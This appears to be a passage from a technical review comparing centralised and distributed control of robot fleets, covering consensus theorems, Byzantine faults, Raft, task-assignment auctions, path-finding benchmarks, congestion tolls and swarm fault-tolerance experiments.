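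The theorem also applies to a central server, so it is not a reason to use one. If all units send their preferences to one machine and wait for its answer, they will wait forever if that machine stops.

In practice engineers relax one of the assumptions. Fischer and colleagues mention requiring only that a decision be reached with probability 1, which allows endless runs if their probability is zero. Other methods rely on timing. According to *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* (Gilbert and Lynch, 2012), units with synchronised clocks and known limits on delay can agree despite any number of crashes, and need f + 1 rounds to tolerate f crashes. If these conditions hold only eventually, but for long enough, the units can agree as long as fewer than half crash. Most working systems are built for this last case.

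### Machines that send false messages

A Byzantine fault is harder to handle than a machine going silent. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which a commander sends an order to several lieutenants and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

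A controller and two robots cannot guarantee agreement if even one of the three is faulty. Suppose the controller tells robot 1 to take aisle A, and robot 2 reports that the controller told it to take aisle B. If robot 2 is faulty, robot 1 must obey the controller and take A. If the controller is faulty, it may have sent the robots different orders. Robot 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so it must take A in both. By the same reasoning, robot 2 must take B if the controller told it to. A faulty controller can therefore make two healthy robots follow different orders.

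A third robot solves this. Each robot passes on the order it received, then follows the majority of the three orders it holds. If robot 3 is faulty and the controller sent A, robots 1 and 2 each hold at least two As. If the controller is faulty and sent A, B and A, all three robots hold the same three orders and choose A.

Lamport and colleagues proved that tolerating f Byzantine faults requires at least 3f + 1 machines, so a group of twenty can tolerate six. The result is for unsigned messages, whose content the sender fully controls. Their algorithm also assumes that every message arrives correctly, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that machines can detect a missing message, which in practice requires time limits. The basic version requires every machine to be able to message every other. Sending one order takes 9 messages among four machines with one fault allowed, 156 among seven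 with two, and 3,609 among ten with three. The same minimum number of machines applies to approximate agreement, such as when generals only have to attack within ten minutes of one another.

Unforgeable signatures remove the bound. If a faulty controller signs two different orders, the robots can detect the fault by comparing them and fall back on a default. Lamport and colleagues give an algorithm that uses such signatures and works for any number of faulty machines.

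Even then, the value the machines agree on may be wrong. If the controller reads a broken sensor and sends every machine the same wrong number, they will all use it. And f counts every faulty machine, so if a software fault makes all twenty identical robots in a group send false messages, f is twenty, which is more than a group of that size can tolerate.

### When the network splits

If the radio link between the east and west halves of the warehouse fails, the two halves can't exchange messages. An eastern robot might then reserve shelf 12 shortly before a western robot checks whether it is free. The western machines would have exactly the same information as if nobody had reserved the shelf. They could report the shelf free and risk sending two robots to it, or wait, perhaps for as long as the link is down.

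*Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services* (Gilbert and Lynch, 2002) turned this argument into a theorem, now known as the CAP theorem. Consistency means the answers are the same as if a single machine had handled all requests one at a time. Availability means every request to a working machine eventually gets a response. If the network may lose messages, no system can guarantee both. *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015) points out that researchers knew of the trade-off in the 1970s.

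Clocks help only a little. With timers and a known limit on message delays, a system can limit outdated answers to periods when messages are being lost. Without them, it cannot guarantee even that, because a slow message looks the same as a lost one.

Central control amounts to choosing consistency, because one server keeps the list of reservations and robots that cannot reach it get no answer. Distributed robots can favor consistency for some decisions and availability for others. Gilbert and Lynch (2012) describe an airline booking system that accepts old seat counts while the plane is mostly empty and requires fresher ones as it fills. A warehouse robot could likewise keep delivering shelves it already carries while the network is split, but stay out of a one-lane aisle if it cannot confirm the reservation.

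### Elected leaders and copied records

A system can have one decision-maker without depending on one machine. Usually, the controller runs on several servers that keep the same record of commands and elect one of themselves as leader. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) presents Raft, a widely taught example. With five servers, Raft works as follows.

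1. The leader sends the other four a regular signal called a heartbeat. If a server hears nothing for a random time, typically between 150 and 300 milliseconds, it assumes that the leader has gone and stands for election.
2. It starts a new term, which has a higher number than the last, votes for itself and asks the others for their votes. Each server votes at most once per term, and the candidate needs three votes out of five. Any two groups of three share at least one server, so a term cannot have two leaders.
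3. The new leader adds each incoming command to its record and sends it to the others. Once three servers have stored it, the command is committed, and the leader carries it out.
4. A server refuses to vote for a candidate whose record is less up to date than its own. Any three voters include at least one of the three servers that stored a committed command, so no candidate without that command can win.

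A leader that loses contact with the other servers may keep acting as leader. It cannot commit anything, because it cannot reach two other servers, and servers in a later term reject its messages. Robots that take orders from such a group need a similar rule, or they may follow orders from a leader that the servers have already replaced.

The random waiting times matter because servers that all stand for election at once split the vote. Ongaro and Ousterhout repeatedly crashed the leader of a five-server group under conditions chosen to encourage split votes. With identical waiting times, an election consistently took more than 10 seconds. Adding 5 milliseconds of randomness reduced the median time without a leader to 287 milliseconds. Random waits of 12 to 24 milliseconds reduced the average to 35 milliseconds. With shorter waits, the leader has trouble sending its heartbeats before other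 servers start an election, and the group may replace a healthy leader.

The theorem of Fischer and colleagues still applies to Raft. Bad timing or a network split can leave the servers without a leader, but neither can make their committed records disagree. During a split, only a side with at least three of the five servers can continue. Ongaro and Ousterhout assume that servers fail by stopping, so Raft does not protect against a server that sends false information.

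Replicating the server makes the warehouse system much more reliable. Five servers that each work with probability 0.99 lack a working majority only about 0.001% of the time. With fifteen robots needed and no shared faults, the system then fails on about 0.034% of shifts, compared with 0.033% with no server and 1.0% with a single server. If a tenth of each server's failures stop all five together, the system fails on about 0.13% of shifts, still far less often than with one server. The usual objection to central control, that it has a single point of failure, is therefore much weaker against a replicated controller whose servers fail independently than against a controller on one machine. Robots can also elect a leader from among themselves, though their radio links are usually worse than a data centre's cables.

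### Overloads that spread

These probabilities assume that breakdowns are independent or share a cause, but one breakdown can also cause another. For example, twenty robots in a ring might each have one unit of work and be able to handle 1.4. If one stops and its work is split equally between its two neighbours, each neighbour has 1.5 units and stops too. Each then passes its 1.5 units to the next robot outwards, which now has 2.5, and the failure spreads around the whole ring. To survive one breakdown, every robot would need 50% spare capacity, whereas about 5% would be enough if all nineteen remaining robots shared the lost work equally. This is a reason to look beyond immediate neighbours when reassigning work, even in a team that otherwise decides locally.

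In larger networks, the risk of cascading failure depends on how unevenly the load is spread. Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, simulated networks of about 5,000 nodes in which every pair exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest path. A node's load is the number of these paths that pass through it, and its capacity is (1 + α) times its initial load. When a node fails, its traffic is rerouted, any node that is now overloaded also fails, and the process repeats.

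In networks where a few nodes had very many links, a random failure usually did little, but removing one of the most heavily loaded nodes, with a capacity margin of α = 0.2, shut down or disconnected more than 3,000 others. In a network where every node had exactly three links, neither kind of removal caused a cascade, even with α as low as 0.05. At that margin, a comparable network with uneven links kept less than 10% of its largest connected group after losing a key node. On a map of the western United States power grid, losing one heavily loaded station cut the largest connected group by more than half, even when every station could carry twice its normal load.

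When machines have little spare capacity, there is also less time to react. The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) reports that overloads spread at a nearly constant speed, which is higher when nodes have less spare capacity. Nodes in Motter and Lai's model cannot refuse traffic, so the model probably overstates the danger for machines that can. A robot that refuses work beyond its capacity stops the cascade, but orders will be late.

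## Algorithms for sharing out tasks and planning routes

Even if no machine fails, a fleet's performance depends on the algorithms that give each robot a job and a route. Some need a central computer and others can run on the robots themselves, but the choice of algorithm often affects the quality of the plan more than where it runs.

### Two robots and two jobs

Robot A is 1 metre from job 1 and 2 metres from job 2. Robot B is 2 metres from job 1 and 9 metres from job 2. A simple rule is to pair the closest robot and job first, then the closest of those left over. Under this rule, A goes to job 1 and B goes to job 2, for a total of 10 metres. Sending A to job 2 and B to job 1 would reduce the total to 4 metres.

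Twenty robots can be assigned to twenty jobs in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, too many for a server to compare one by one. The Hungarian method, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the best assignment without comparing them all. It works because subtracting the same amount from all of one robot's distances to the jobs does not change which assignment is best, since every assignment uses exactly one of those distances. The same is true of subtracting an amount from every robot's distance to one job.

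| | Distances to jobs 1 and 2 | After subtracting each robot's smallest distance | After subtracting each job's smallest remaining number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 1, 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Robot B | 2, 9 | 0, 7 | 0, 6 |

The subtracted amounts are 1, 2 and 1, which total 4. Since no remaining number is negative, every assignment takes at least 4 metres. The assignment that uses only zeros, A to job 2 and B to job 1, takes exactly 4. In larger problems, the first zeros may not give every robot a job, so the method adjusts the subtracted amounts until the zeros do. The number of steps grows roughly as the cube of the number of robots, so an ordinary computer can handle hundreds of robots in a fraction of a second.

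### Reaching the same answer by bidding

Bertsekas (2023), in *New Auction Algorithms for the Assignment Problem and Extensions*, describes a method he first proposed in 1979. Each job's price starts at zero, and a robot's profit from a job is the job's value to it minus the price. A robot without a job bids for the most profitable one, raising its price until that job is less profitable than the robot's second choice by a small amount ε.

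If a job's value is 10 minus the distance to it, A values the two jobs at 9 and 8, and B values them at 8 and 1. With ε = 0.4, the auction takes three bids.

1. A's profits are 9 and 8. A bids for job 1 and raises its price to 1.4.
2. B's profits are 6.6 and 1. B bids for job 1, raises its price to 7.4 and takes it from A.
3. A's profits are now 1.6 and 8. A bids for job 2 and raises its price to 6.8.

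Both robots now have a job, and the total distance is 4 metres. We can use the final prices to prove that no assignment is better. A job's value is its profit plus its price, so no assignment can be worth more than the robots' highest available profits plus all the prices. Here that limit is 1.6 + 0.6 + 7.4 + 6.8 = 16.4. The auction's assignment is worth 16, and since all the values are whole numbers, 16 is the maximum. Bertsekas shows that with n robots the total value is within nε of the maximum, and equals the maximum if the values are whole numbers and ε is below 1/n.

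A small ε can make the auction slow. If three robots compete for two jobs worth 100 each and the third job is worthless, they outbid one another in tiny steps. With ε = 0.3, this takes more than 300 bids. The usual remedy is to run the auction with a large ε first, then repeat it with smaller ones, starting from the prices already reached.

The bidders can be parts of one program on a server or robots that exchange messages, and the auction remains valid even if they act at different times. Robots that run this auction among themselves therefore get 4 metres, compared with 10 metres for a server that uses the closest-pair rule.

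### Auctions without an auctioneer

Bidders need to know the current prices, which is difficult if each robot can reach only its neighbours. Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, give two algorithms for this situation. In the simpler one, the consensus-based auction algorithm, each robot takes at most one job. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (2026) describes a working version:

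- Each robot keeps a list of the highest bid it knows of for each job, and who made it.
- It chooses the job with the best score among those where its own score beats the listed bid, and enters itself as the winner.
- It sends changes in its list to its neighbours, who keep the higher bid and pass it on. A fixed rule settles ties.
- A robot that learns of a higher bid for its job gives the job up and can bid again.

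A bid here is the robot's score for the job, with no prices. In the example, A bids 9 for job 1 and B bids 8. When B receives A's bid, it takes job 2, for a score of 1, and the robots drive 10 metres, the same as under the closest-pair rule on a server. *Decentralizing Coordination in Open Vehicle Fleets for Scalable and Dynamic Task Allocation* (2024) notes that the algorithm always matches a central procedure that repeatedly makes the best remaining choice. The extra 6 metres therefore come from the rule, and the robots would also drive them if a server applied it.

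Choi and colleagues' algorithms guarantee at least half of the best possible total score. When each robot takes one job, this is because each robot-job pair they choose rules out at most two pairs from the best assignment, one with the same robot and one with the same job, and neither scores higher than the chosen pair. In the example, the robots score 10 out of a possible 16.

The guarantee applies to scores, so it does little to limit distance. If a job's value were 100 minus the distance, the same two trips would score 190 out of a possible 196, or 97%, though the robots would still drive two and a half times as far as necessary. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) likewise reports that the usual scores are poorly suited to minimising total cost.

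In the consensus-based bundle algorithm, each robot builds a list of several jobs. It tries each available job at every position in its route, adds the one that raises its score most, and repeats. If another robot outbids it for a job, it drops that job and all those it added later, because it calculated the later jobs' scores on the assumption that it would do the lost job.

The bundle algorithm's guarantee holds only if the jobs a robot already has never make another job more valuable to it. Scoring each job as a fixed reward minus the extra driving breaks this condition. Suppose two shelves are 20 metres away and 1 metre apart, and each job has a reward of 100. The second shelf is worth about 80 by itself, but 99 to a robot that is already going to the first. Choi and colleagues show that robots still reach an assignment without conflicts when their information about the situation is inconsistent.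 However, a robot that is wrong about its own position bids the wrong score. The guarantee of half the best total then applies to the wrong scores, and the assignment may really be worth much less.

*Decentralizing Coordination in Open Vehicle Fleets* cites a later distributed method that guarantees at least 63% of the best possible score when extra jobs never reduce a robot's total score, and 37% when they can. The *Grouping Auction-Consensus* paper reports that a later version of the bundle algorithm, which sends messages only after certain events, assigned tasks equally well with 52% fewer messages. Jobs that appear or change partway through are still a main difficulty, according to *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026).

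### Three ways to avoid collisions

In the standard model of route planning, robots move on a grid, one cell per step. Two robots may not enter the same cell or swap places. At each step, a robot can wait or move in one of four directions, so twenty robots have up to 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, joint moves. Finding the best routes is NP-hard.

Joint search looks for the best plan for all the robots together. Conflict-based search, a widely used method, first plans each robot's route as if it were alone. When two routes collide, it considers two cases, one for each robot. In each case, it bars that robot from the cell at that moment and replans only that robot's route. It always continues with the case that has the best plan so far, so the first plan without collisions is also the best. But the number of cases can double with every collision. In *Towards Information-Optimized Multi-Agent Path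 Finding* (2025), conflict-based search solved every task with 10 to 30 robots on a 32-by-32 grid, 65% with 40 to 60, and none with 70 or more. A hybrid method that limits how much information the robots share solved 85% with 100 robots.

Planning by priority is faster. The first robot takes its shortest route, the second takes the shortest route that avoids the first, and so on. Twenty robots therefore need only twenty searches. However, the order matters because an early robot's route can leave a later one with no way through.

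Local rules determine only each robot's next step. In PIBT (priority inheritance with backtracking), the robot with the highest priority moves to the cell it prefers. If another robot is there, that robot inherits the priority and has to move away. If it cannot move, the first robot tries another cell. Each decision is quick, but the rule does not account for jams further along the aisle.

In *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared these approaches in simulated warehouses where robots kept receiving new jobs. They also trained a neural network to choose the priority order. The table gives the jobs completed per robot over 800 steps on a crowded layout modelled on warehouses of the automation company Symbotic. Each method had one second of computing time per plan.

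| Method | 80 robots | 100 robots | 120 robots | Seconds per plan, 120 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict-based search | 3.3 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| Search over priorities | 20.8 | 14.0 | 1.8 | 1.00 |
| PIBT | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 0.21 |
| WPPL (a PIBT plan, then repeated repairs) | 16.3 | 13.7 | 10.1 | 1.00 |
| Best of five random priority orders | 16.5 | 11.4 | 8.2 | 0.96 |
| Best of five learned priority orders | 18.4 | 15.4 | 11.3 | 0.99 |

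Searching over priorities was best with 80 robots, but it was nearly useless with 120 because it ran out of time. Congestion also limited the best methods. With learned priority orders, 100 robots completed about 1,540 jobs, but 120 robots completed about 1,360. With 80 robots, 83% of plans from random orders were infeasible before repair, compared with 34% from learned orders. With 120 robots, the figures were 99% and 97%.

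Zheng and colleagues report that learned orders completed 25% more jobs on average than random ones when both used the same number of robots and the same planning horizon. When each method used the settings that suited it best, the advantage was 8% on the Symbotic layout and 6% on a layout modelled on an Amazon warehouse. An operator who can choose the fleet size should expect the smaller gains.

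### From ten thousand robots to a million

In *Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Shared Spatial Fields*, Choe (2026) simulated 10,000 robots under a central learned controller. At each step, a neural network processes the whole map once and gives every cell a score for each possible move. The controller combines these scores with each robot's goal, then adjusts the result where several robots would move into the same cell.

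| Method | Goals per step, warehouse | Goals per step, Berlin streets | Milliseconds per step, warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choe's controller | 42.3 | 33.0 | 8.4 |
| WPPL | 42.8 | 19.9 | 1,809 |
| SILLM, a learned method, with routes that avoid congestion | 35.4 | 30.0 | 277 |
| PIBT | 19.1 | 14.9 | 7.4 |

A central controller can therefore be almost as fast as a simple local rule and complete more than twice as many jobs, though this comparison excludes the time spent preparing each map. In narrow passages, the robots formed one-way traffic without being programmed to. When Choe trained the controller to look four steps ahead instead of one, the share of robots that turned back in a passage fell from 12.3% to 7.1%, and the number of goals that 400 robots completed per step rose from 8.38 to 9.17.

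At extreme densities, however, Choe's controller suddenly completed far fewer goals. Choe suspects this happens because the controller's last step picks each robot's move separately, so many moves conflict and have to be cancelled.

Robots that choose their moves separately can make incompatible choices. *Decentralized Master-Mind* (Vyaltsev, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two robots that must swap ends of a one-lane corridor with a single side bay. At one point either robot may go while the other waits. If each picks "go" or "wait" at random, then half the time both go or both wait. Three earlier learned methods did no better, even though their robots exchanged messages, because each robot still made its random choice separately afterwards. In the paper's method, the robots send each other provisional choices and revise them over several rounds. They chose compatible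 moves 94.8% of the time after four rounds and 99.9% after twelve. A fixed rule, such as letting the lower-numbered robot go first, would also work in this corridor, but it would not always give good routes on a crowded floor.

Without any central correction, the method solved every test with 192 robots in a warehouse and 92% of those with 256 robots on city maps. In the tests it solved, the robots' total travel time was typically 0.6% to 10% higher than with LaCAM*, a strong central planner, depending on the type of map. This is good evidence that local decisions can work nearly as well as central ones, at least in simulations where messages always arrive.

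Vyaltsev and colleagues also ran 1,600 larger tasks with up to 8,000 robots. Their learned method solved 1,598, compared with 1,569 for LG-LaCAM, the best of the central search planners. Its median time was 8.3 seconds, compared with 5.6 for LG-LaCAM. Control was hybrid in these tests, because a central program checked the proposed moves for collisions and broke repeating patterns. The methods also had different limits, 600 seconds for LG-LaCAM and 5,000 steps for the learned method.

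A smaller version of the method, with the same kind of collision check, brought 1,048,576 robots to their goals in all four of its largest maze tests. This took an average of 4.3 hours on four graphics processors. PIBT took less than a third as long per step, but 11% of its robots were still not at their goals after 32,768 steps.

AI can also write the planning program itself. In *Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026), an AI agent wrote and revised a planner that outperformed the top two entries from the 2024 League of Robot Runners, a route-planning competition. On the most crowded map, with 800 robots, successive versions completed about 2,400, 3,000 and over 4,000 tasks. One improvement made waiting robots turn in advance towards their next move. The search took 42 hours and about $700 of computing, while the finished planner has to respond within one second.

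### Traffic in warehouses

Real robots accelerate, turn and stop less neatly than robots on a grid. *DeepFleet* notes that many planners that work well with simple robot models are hard to scale to realistic ones. Amazon's models therefore learn from recorded traffic, on floors where a central coordinator issues the tasks. In tests on seven warehouse floors, the best model forecast positions 60 seconds ahead with an average error of 8.7 metres, and the share of time that robots lose to congestion with an error of 3.4%. This model uses only each robot's surroundings, including the 30 nearest other robots. A model almost nine times as large, with a view of the whole floor, had errors of 16.1 metres and 9.6%, though it had trained on much less data. These figures measure only the accuracy of forecasts, which help only if the coordinator can use them to send robots elsewhere.

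Traffic also affects which assignment is best. *GRAND* (2025) trains a model to assign tasks with congestion in mind and uses a conventional planner for the routes. In a test with 200 robots, this method completed 20,752 tasks, compared with 19,781 for another method, even though its robots took longer on average to reach a task (24.0 seconds compared with 10.2). On one test map, GRAND's assignments led to 20% fewer conflicts than those of a competition winner. Sending the nearest free robot can therefore be a mistake even when the distances are correct, because its trip may slow down other robots.

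### When each robot minimises its own time

Suppose twenty robots drive from a dock to a storage area. The long road always takes 20 minutes. The short road takes as many minutes as there are robots on it. If every robot minimises its own time, all twenty may take the short road. The short road then also takes 20 minutes, so no robot gains by switching, and the total travel time is 400 minutes. With ten robots on each road, the total is 10 × 10 + 10 × 20 = 300 minutes.

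The ratio here is 4/3. The price of anarchy is the highest such ratio between the worst outcome in which no unit gains by switching routes alone and the best possible plan. In 2002, Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that it is at most 4/3 on any road network if delays grow linearly with traffic and each unit is a tiny part of the traffic. If delays grow as the cube of traffic, it can reach about 1.9. If delays are linear but each unit is a noticeable part of the traffic, it can reach 5/2 on some networks.

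This loss occurs because each robot takes the route that is fastest for itself. A server that assigned routes on the same basis would cause the same jam. Robots could split evenly without a server if each one also counted the delay it imposes on others.

A toll can make each robot take into account the delay it causes others. With x robots on the short road, each one slows the other x − 1 by a minute, so the toll is x − 1 minutes. With ten robots there, travel time and toll add up to 10 + 9 = 19 minutes, which is less than the 20 minutes on the long road. An eleventh robot would face 11 + 10 = 21, so it stays on the long road. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (2012) gives the general result that when each unit is a tiny part of the traffic, such tolls lead self-interested units to the best overall plan.

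In a fleet with one owner, the toll is only a number in the software. If it is a real payment that nobody gets back, most of the gain disappears. In the example, time and tolls together come to 390, hardly less than the original 400. With linear delays and very many small units, these tolls bring no gain once the payments are counted as a cost.

Tolls also work less well if units value time and money differently. *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* (2017) notes that charging for the added delay does not produce the best traffic pattern in that case. When each unit is a noticeable part of the traffic, there may be several stable outcomes, some worse than without tolls. *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (2019) shows that with linear delays, these tolls can raise the worst ratio from 5/2 to at least 3.

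However, the worst outcomes may be easy to disturb. When all twenty robots take the short road, any one of them would do just as well on the long road, and if one switches, the total falls from 400 to 381. *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (2026) calculates that the worst possible ratio falls steadily as units more strongly prefer their current route to the alternatives.

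## Experiments with teams of robots

Physical robots collide, lose radio contact and break down halfway through a job. Several research groups have tested how teams under different control structures cope with these problems. Limits on space, batteries and money keep the number of real robots small, so much of the evidence comes from simulation.

### Five ways to sweep a floor

*Centralization vs. decentralization in multi-robot sweep coverage with ground robots and UAVs* (Jamshidpey, Wahby and colleagues, 2024) tests five control structures on the same task in simulation. Small wheeled robots have to visit each of the 256 squares of a 4-metre by 4-metre floor and spend equal time in each. Obstacles are scattered across the floor, and the robots don't know in advance where they are.

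- **Random walk.** Each robot drives straight on until it meets a wall or an object, then turns. The robots exchange no messages.
- **Beacons.** The robots also walk at random, but drones hovering overhead send robots away from any area that holds more than a quarter of the team.
- **Hybrid formation.** Three drones, each with a view of part of the floor, form a hierarchy and lead the robots up and down the floor in a line.
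- **Central formation.** One drone that sees the whole floor leads the same line.
- **Predetermined.** A planner divides the floor into lanes before the start, and one drone keeps each robot to its lane.

The table gives averages over 50 trials with eight robots and 100 obstacles. An unevenness of 0 would mean that every square got the same attention. In the last three columns, some of the eight robots stop for good at step 400 and stay where they are.

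| Structure | Squares visited | Unevenness | Time steps | Visited, 2 failures | Visited, 4 failures | Visited, 6 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 94% | 11.5 | 7,624 | 91% | 82% | 61% |
| Beacons | 92% | 11.8 | 7,612 | 89% | 80% | 54% |
| Hybrid formation | 100% | 6.4 | 4,101 | 81% | 62% | 42% |
| Central formation | 100% | 5.9 | 4,101 | 81% | 62% | 42% |
| Predetermined | 100% | 2.9 | 3,392 | 79% | 59% | 38% |

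Without failures, the more centralised structures did better on all three measures. With failures, the random walkers visited more squares, but they also kept going much longer. After four failures they took 9,275 steps on average, compared with 4,101 for the formations. When Jamshidpey and colleagues compared the teams at the same moment, the random walkers' advantage disappeared, and with six failures all five structures did about equally well. The random walkers and the beacon team spread their time less evenly than the others in every failure test.

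The centralised teams lost about as much as expected if no other robot took over the failed robots' work. Two of the eight robots were responsible for a quarter of the floor and had done roughly a tenth of their share by step 400, so about 22% of the floor should have remained unvisited. The actual figure was 19% to 21%. The drones kept to their original routes after a failure, and Jamshidpey and colleagues expect that replanning would improve the results substantially. The loss therefore comes mostly from the fixed plan, which the designer can change without giving up central control.

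Larger teams did not favour distributed control. Going from 4 robots to 16 made the two formations 4.6 times faster and the predetermined sweep 3.7 times faster, but the random walkers and the beacon team less than twice as fast. With 16 robots, the central formation covered the floor slightly faster and more evenly than the predetermined sweep. The floor stayed the same size, though, so the larger teams were more crowded. Crowding hinders random walkers most, because they get in each other's way and revisit the same squares.

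Jamshidpey and colleagues didn't test what happens when a supervising drone fails. Central control should be more vulnerable to this fault than to any other, and only the random walk would be immune to it. They also didn't test delays or overloaded radio links, which might matter with hundreds of robots.

### A cloud server and twelve drones

*To Centralize or Not To Centralize* (Hu, Bruno and colleagues, 2018) compares two ways of giving drones jobs such as flying a route or recognising people and buildings in images. The experiments used twelve real drones with a cluster of ten servers, and a simulator for larger fleets. Under central control, a program on one server takes the jobs in order and, among the drones with the right sensors, picks the one whose battery the job will drain least. Under distributed control, each free drone takes the first job on the list that its sensors and battery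 allow. If two drones choose the same job, the first gets it and the other tries again. Both methods keep the list in the cloud, so even the distributed drones need a connection to it.

With the twelve real drones, central and distributed control assigned jobs about equally fast, but jobs took less time under central control. With 1,000 simulated drones, central control still made better choices, but waiting for an assignment could take longer than the job itself. Distributed control assigned jobs about as quickly as it had with twelve drones. At 10,000 drones, most jobs waited a long time for the central controller, which spent about a third of its time exchanging messages and the rest checking the drones and choosing among them. Hu and colleagues estimate that faster networking and several schedulers working from shared data could make central control practical for large fleets.

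The two systems in this comparison differ in the rule for assigning jobs as well as in where the rule runs. The server looks for the best drone for each job, while a drone accepts the first job it can do. The rule probably accounts for some of the difference in quality, as with the auctions in the previous section, and letting drones exchange bids might reduce that difference.

The most surprising result is that central control handled broken links better than distributed control, at least while the server itself stayed connected. Hu and colleagues used drones that differed in sensors, battery charge and processor speed, and repeatedly cut off a random 10% of them from the network. The central controller detected which drones were unreachable and gave their jobs to others, which took extra time. The distributed system had no such procedure, so the jobs it completed took 56% longer on average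 than those under central control, and 18% of its jobs never finished.

### Half-broken robots

In 2006, Winfield and Nembrini objected in *Safety in Numbers* that papers claimed swarms were robust much more often than they supported the claim. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still presents robustness as a consequence of decentralised control, although it also includes simulations in which robots fail.

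Bjerknes and Winfield's *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* describes the best-known counterexample, an experiment in which ten real e-pucks, small wheeled laboratory robots, moved as a group towards an infrared beacon. Each robot senses only whether the beacon's light reaches it or another robot blocks it. Robots in the light keep slightly further away from their neighbours than robots in the shade, and this difference moves the whole group towards the beacon. This works only with at least five robots.

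Bjerknes and Winfield then disabled one or two robots and measured how long the rest took to get clear of them.

| Fault | Average time to get clear |
|---|---|
| A failed robot that causes no delay (calculated) | 328 seconds |
| One robot completely dead | 387 seconds |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 seconds |
| One robot with dead motors but working sensors and signals | 879 seconds |
| Two such robots | 1,279 seconds, in the six runs out of ten that succeeded |

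A robot that fails completely is only an obstacle to the others. A robot that cannot move but still signals looks healthy to the others, so they keep turning back towards it and it acts as an anchor. With two such robots, the swarm failed to reach the beacon in four out of ten runs. In the other six, up to three healthy robots stayed behind with the broken ones.

Bjerknes and Winfield used these trials to model larger swarms. A bigger swarm is wider and moves more slowly, so the time it takes to get clear of a broken robot grows in proportion to the number of robots. They assume that a swarm can cope if no more than 10% of its robots fail in that time, and that each robot runs for eight hours on average before failing. A swarm of ten takes about 15 minutes to get clear and has about a 97% chance of losing no more than one robot in that time. A swarm of forty takes about 59 minutes, during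 which 4.6 robots fail on average. It can tolerate four failures, so it succeeds about half the time.

This is the opposite of the earlier result for the warehouse, where spare robots made the team more reliable. The warehouse job needed a fixed number of robots and a broken one did no harm, whereas here the number needed grows with the swarm and each broken robot affects its neighbours for longer. If the robots run for an average of 24 hours before failing instead of eight, the largest swarm with a 90% chance of success rises from about 20 robots to about 70.

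The figure for forty robots comes from the model, and the 10% limit comes from trials with only ten robots, so the exact numbers may well be wrong for real swarms. The result also depends on how the robots move. Robots that can each do the whole job alone, such as the random walkers, would not be held in place by failed ones. Still, this one counterexample shows that distributed control does not guarantee robustness.

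Milner and colleagues argue that researchers should state which fault a swarm tolerates, and in how many robots. In their simulated warehouse, 25 healthy robots delivered 39 items in 500 seconds. With two robots that could not communicate, the swarm delivered 41. With two that could pick items up but not deliver them, it delivered only 15, because items had to be delivered in order and the next one was stuck on a broken robot. On their robustness formula, where any positive score passes, the first fault scores about +13 and the second about −54. A single robot with the second fault did no measurable harm, so a test with only one faulty robot would have missed the problem.

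Readers still need the original numbers to interpret these scores. When Milner and colleagues increased the warehouse's width setting from 0.5 to 2 metres, deliveries fell from 47 to 8, which still counts as adaptable. When they increased the number of stored items from 60 to 70, deliveries fell only from 44 to 31, yet this counts as not adaptable.

### Repair before failure

In these tests, faults appear suddenly, but O'Keeffe and Millard (2023) point out in *Predictive Fault Tolerance for Autonomous Robot Swarms* that real robots more often wear out gradually. They simulated five robots digging a tunnel, where dust slowly damages sensors, digging tools or motors.

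Sensor wear did the least harm, because the tunnel stayed short and one robot with good sensors was enough to keep the team in contact with the entrance. But in every run where all five robots had worn sensors, they lost track of where they were. Robots with worn digging tools dug less and blocked the others' way to the soil. Robots with worn motors eventually ran out of battery and stopped in the tunnel.

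O'Keeffe and Millard's remedy detects wear from power use, because a worn motor or tool uses about twice as much power before the robot slows down noticeably. Each robot keeps up to 50 recent power readings for each activity and goes back for maintenance if the median of those readings passes a threshold. In the cases tested, this improved the team's performance and prevented robots from failing. A later study, *Anticipating Degradation* (2025), found that predicting faults worked at least as well as reacting to them in almost all its tests.

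A robot can monitor its own power use, so this method needs no central controller. It does need a safe place for repairs and a person or machine to do them. It would also miss faults that don't show up in the power readings, such as a software error that sends a healthy robot to the wrong place.

### A hierarchy that robots build themselves

Parker objected that hierarchies recover badly when a robot near the top fails (see the first section). In *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms*, Zhu, Oguz and colleagues (2024) try to avoid this by letting the robots build the hierarchy themselves and change it during the job. Jamshidpey and colleagues used this system for their hybrid formation.

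All the robots run the same program, and each starts as the "brain", or leader, of a group of one. A brain holds a map of the target hierarchy, including which robots should link to each other and where each should be. When two groups meet, each tries to recruit the other. If they agree, one brain gives up its role and its robots join the other group. The remaining brain sends each robot directly below it the part of the map that robot has to fill, and the robot then recruits and places its own subordinates in the same way.

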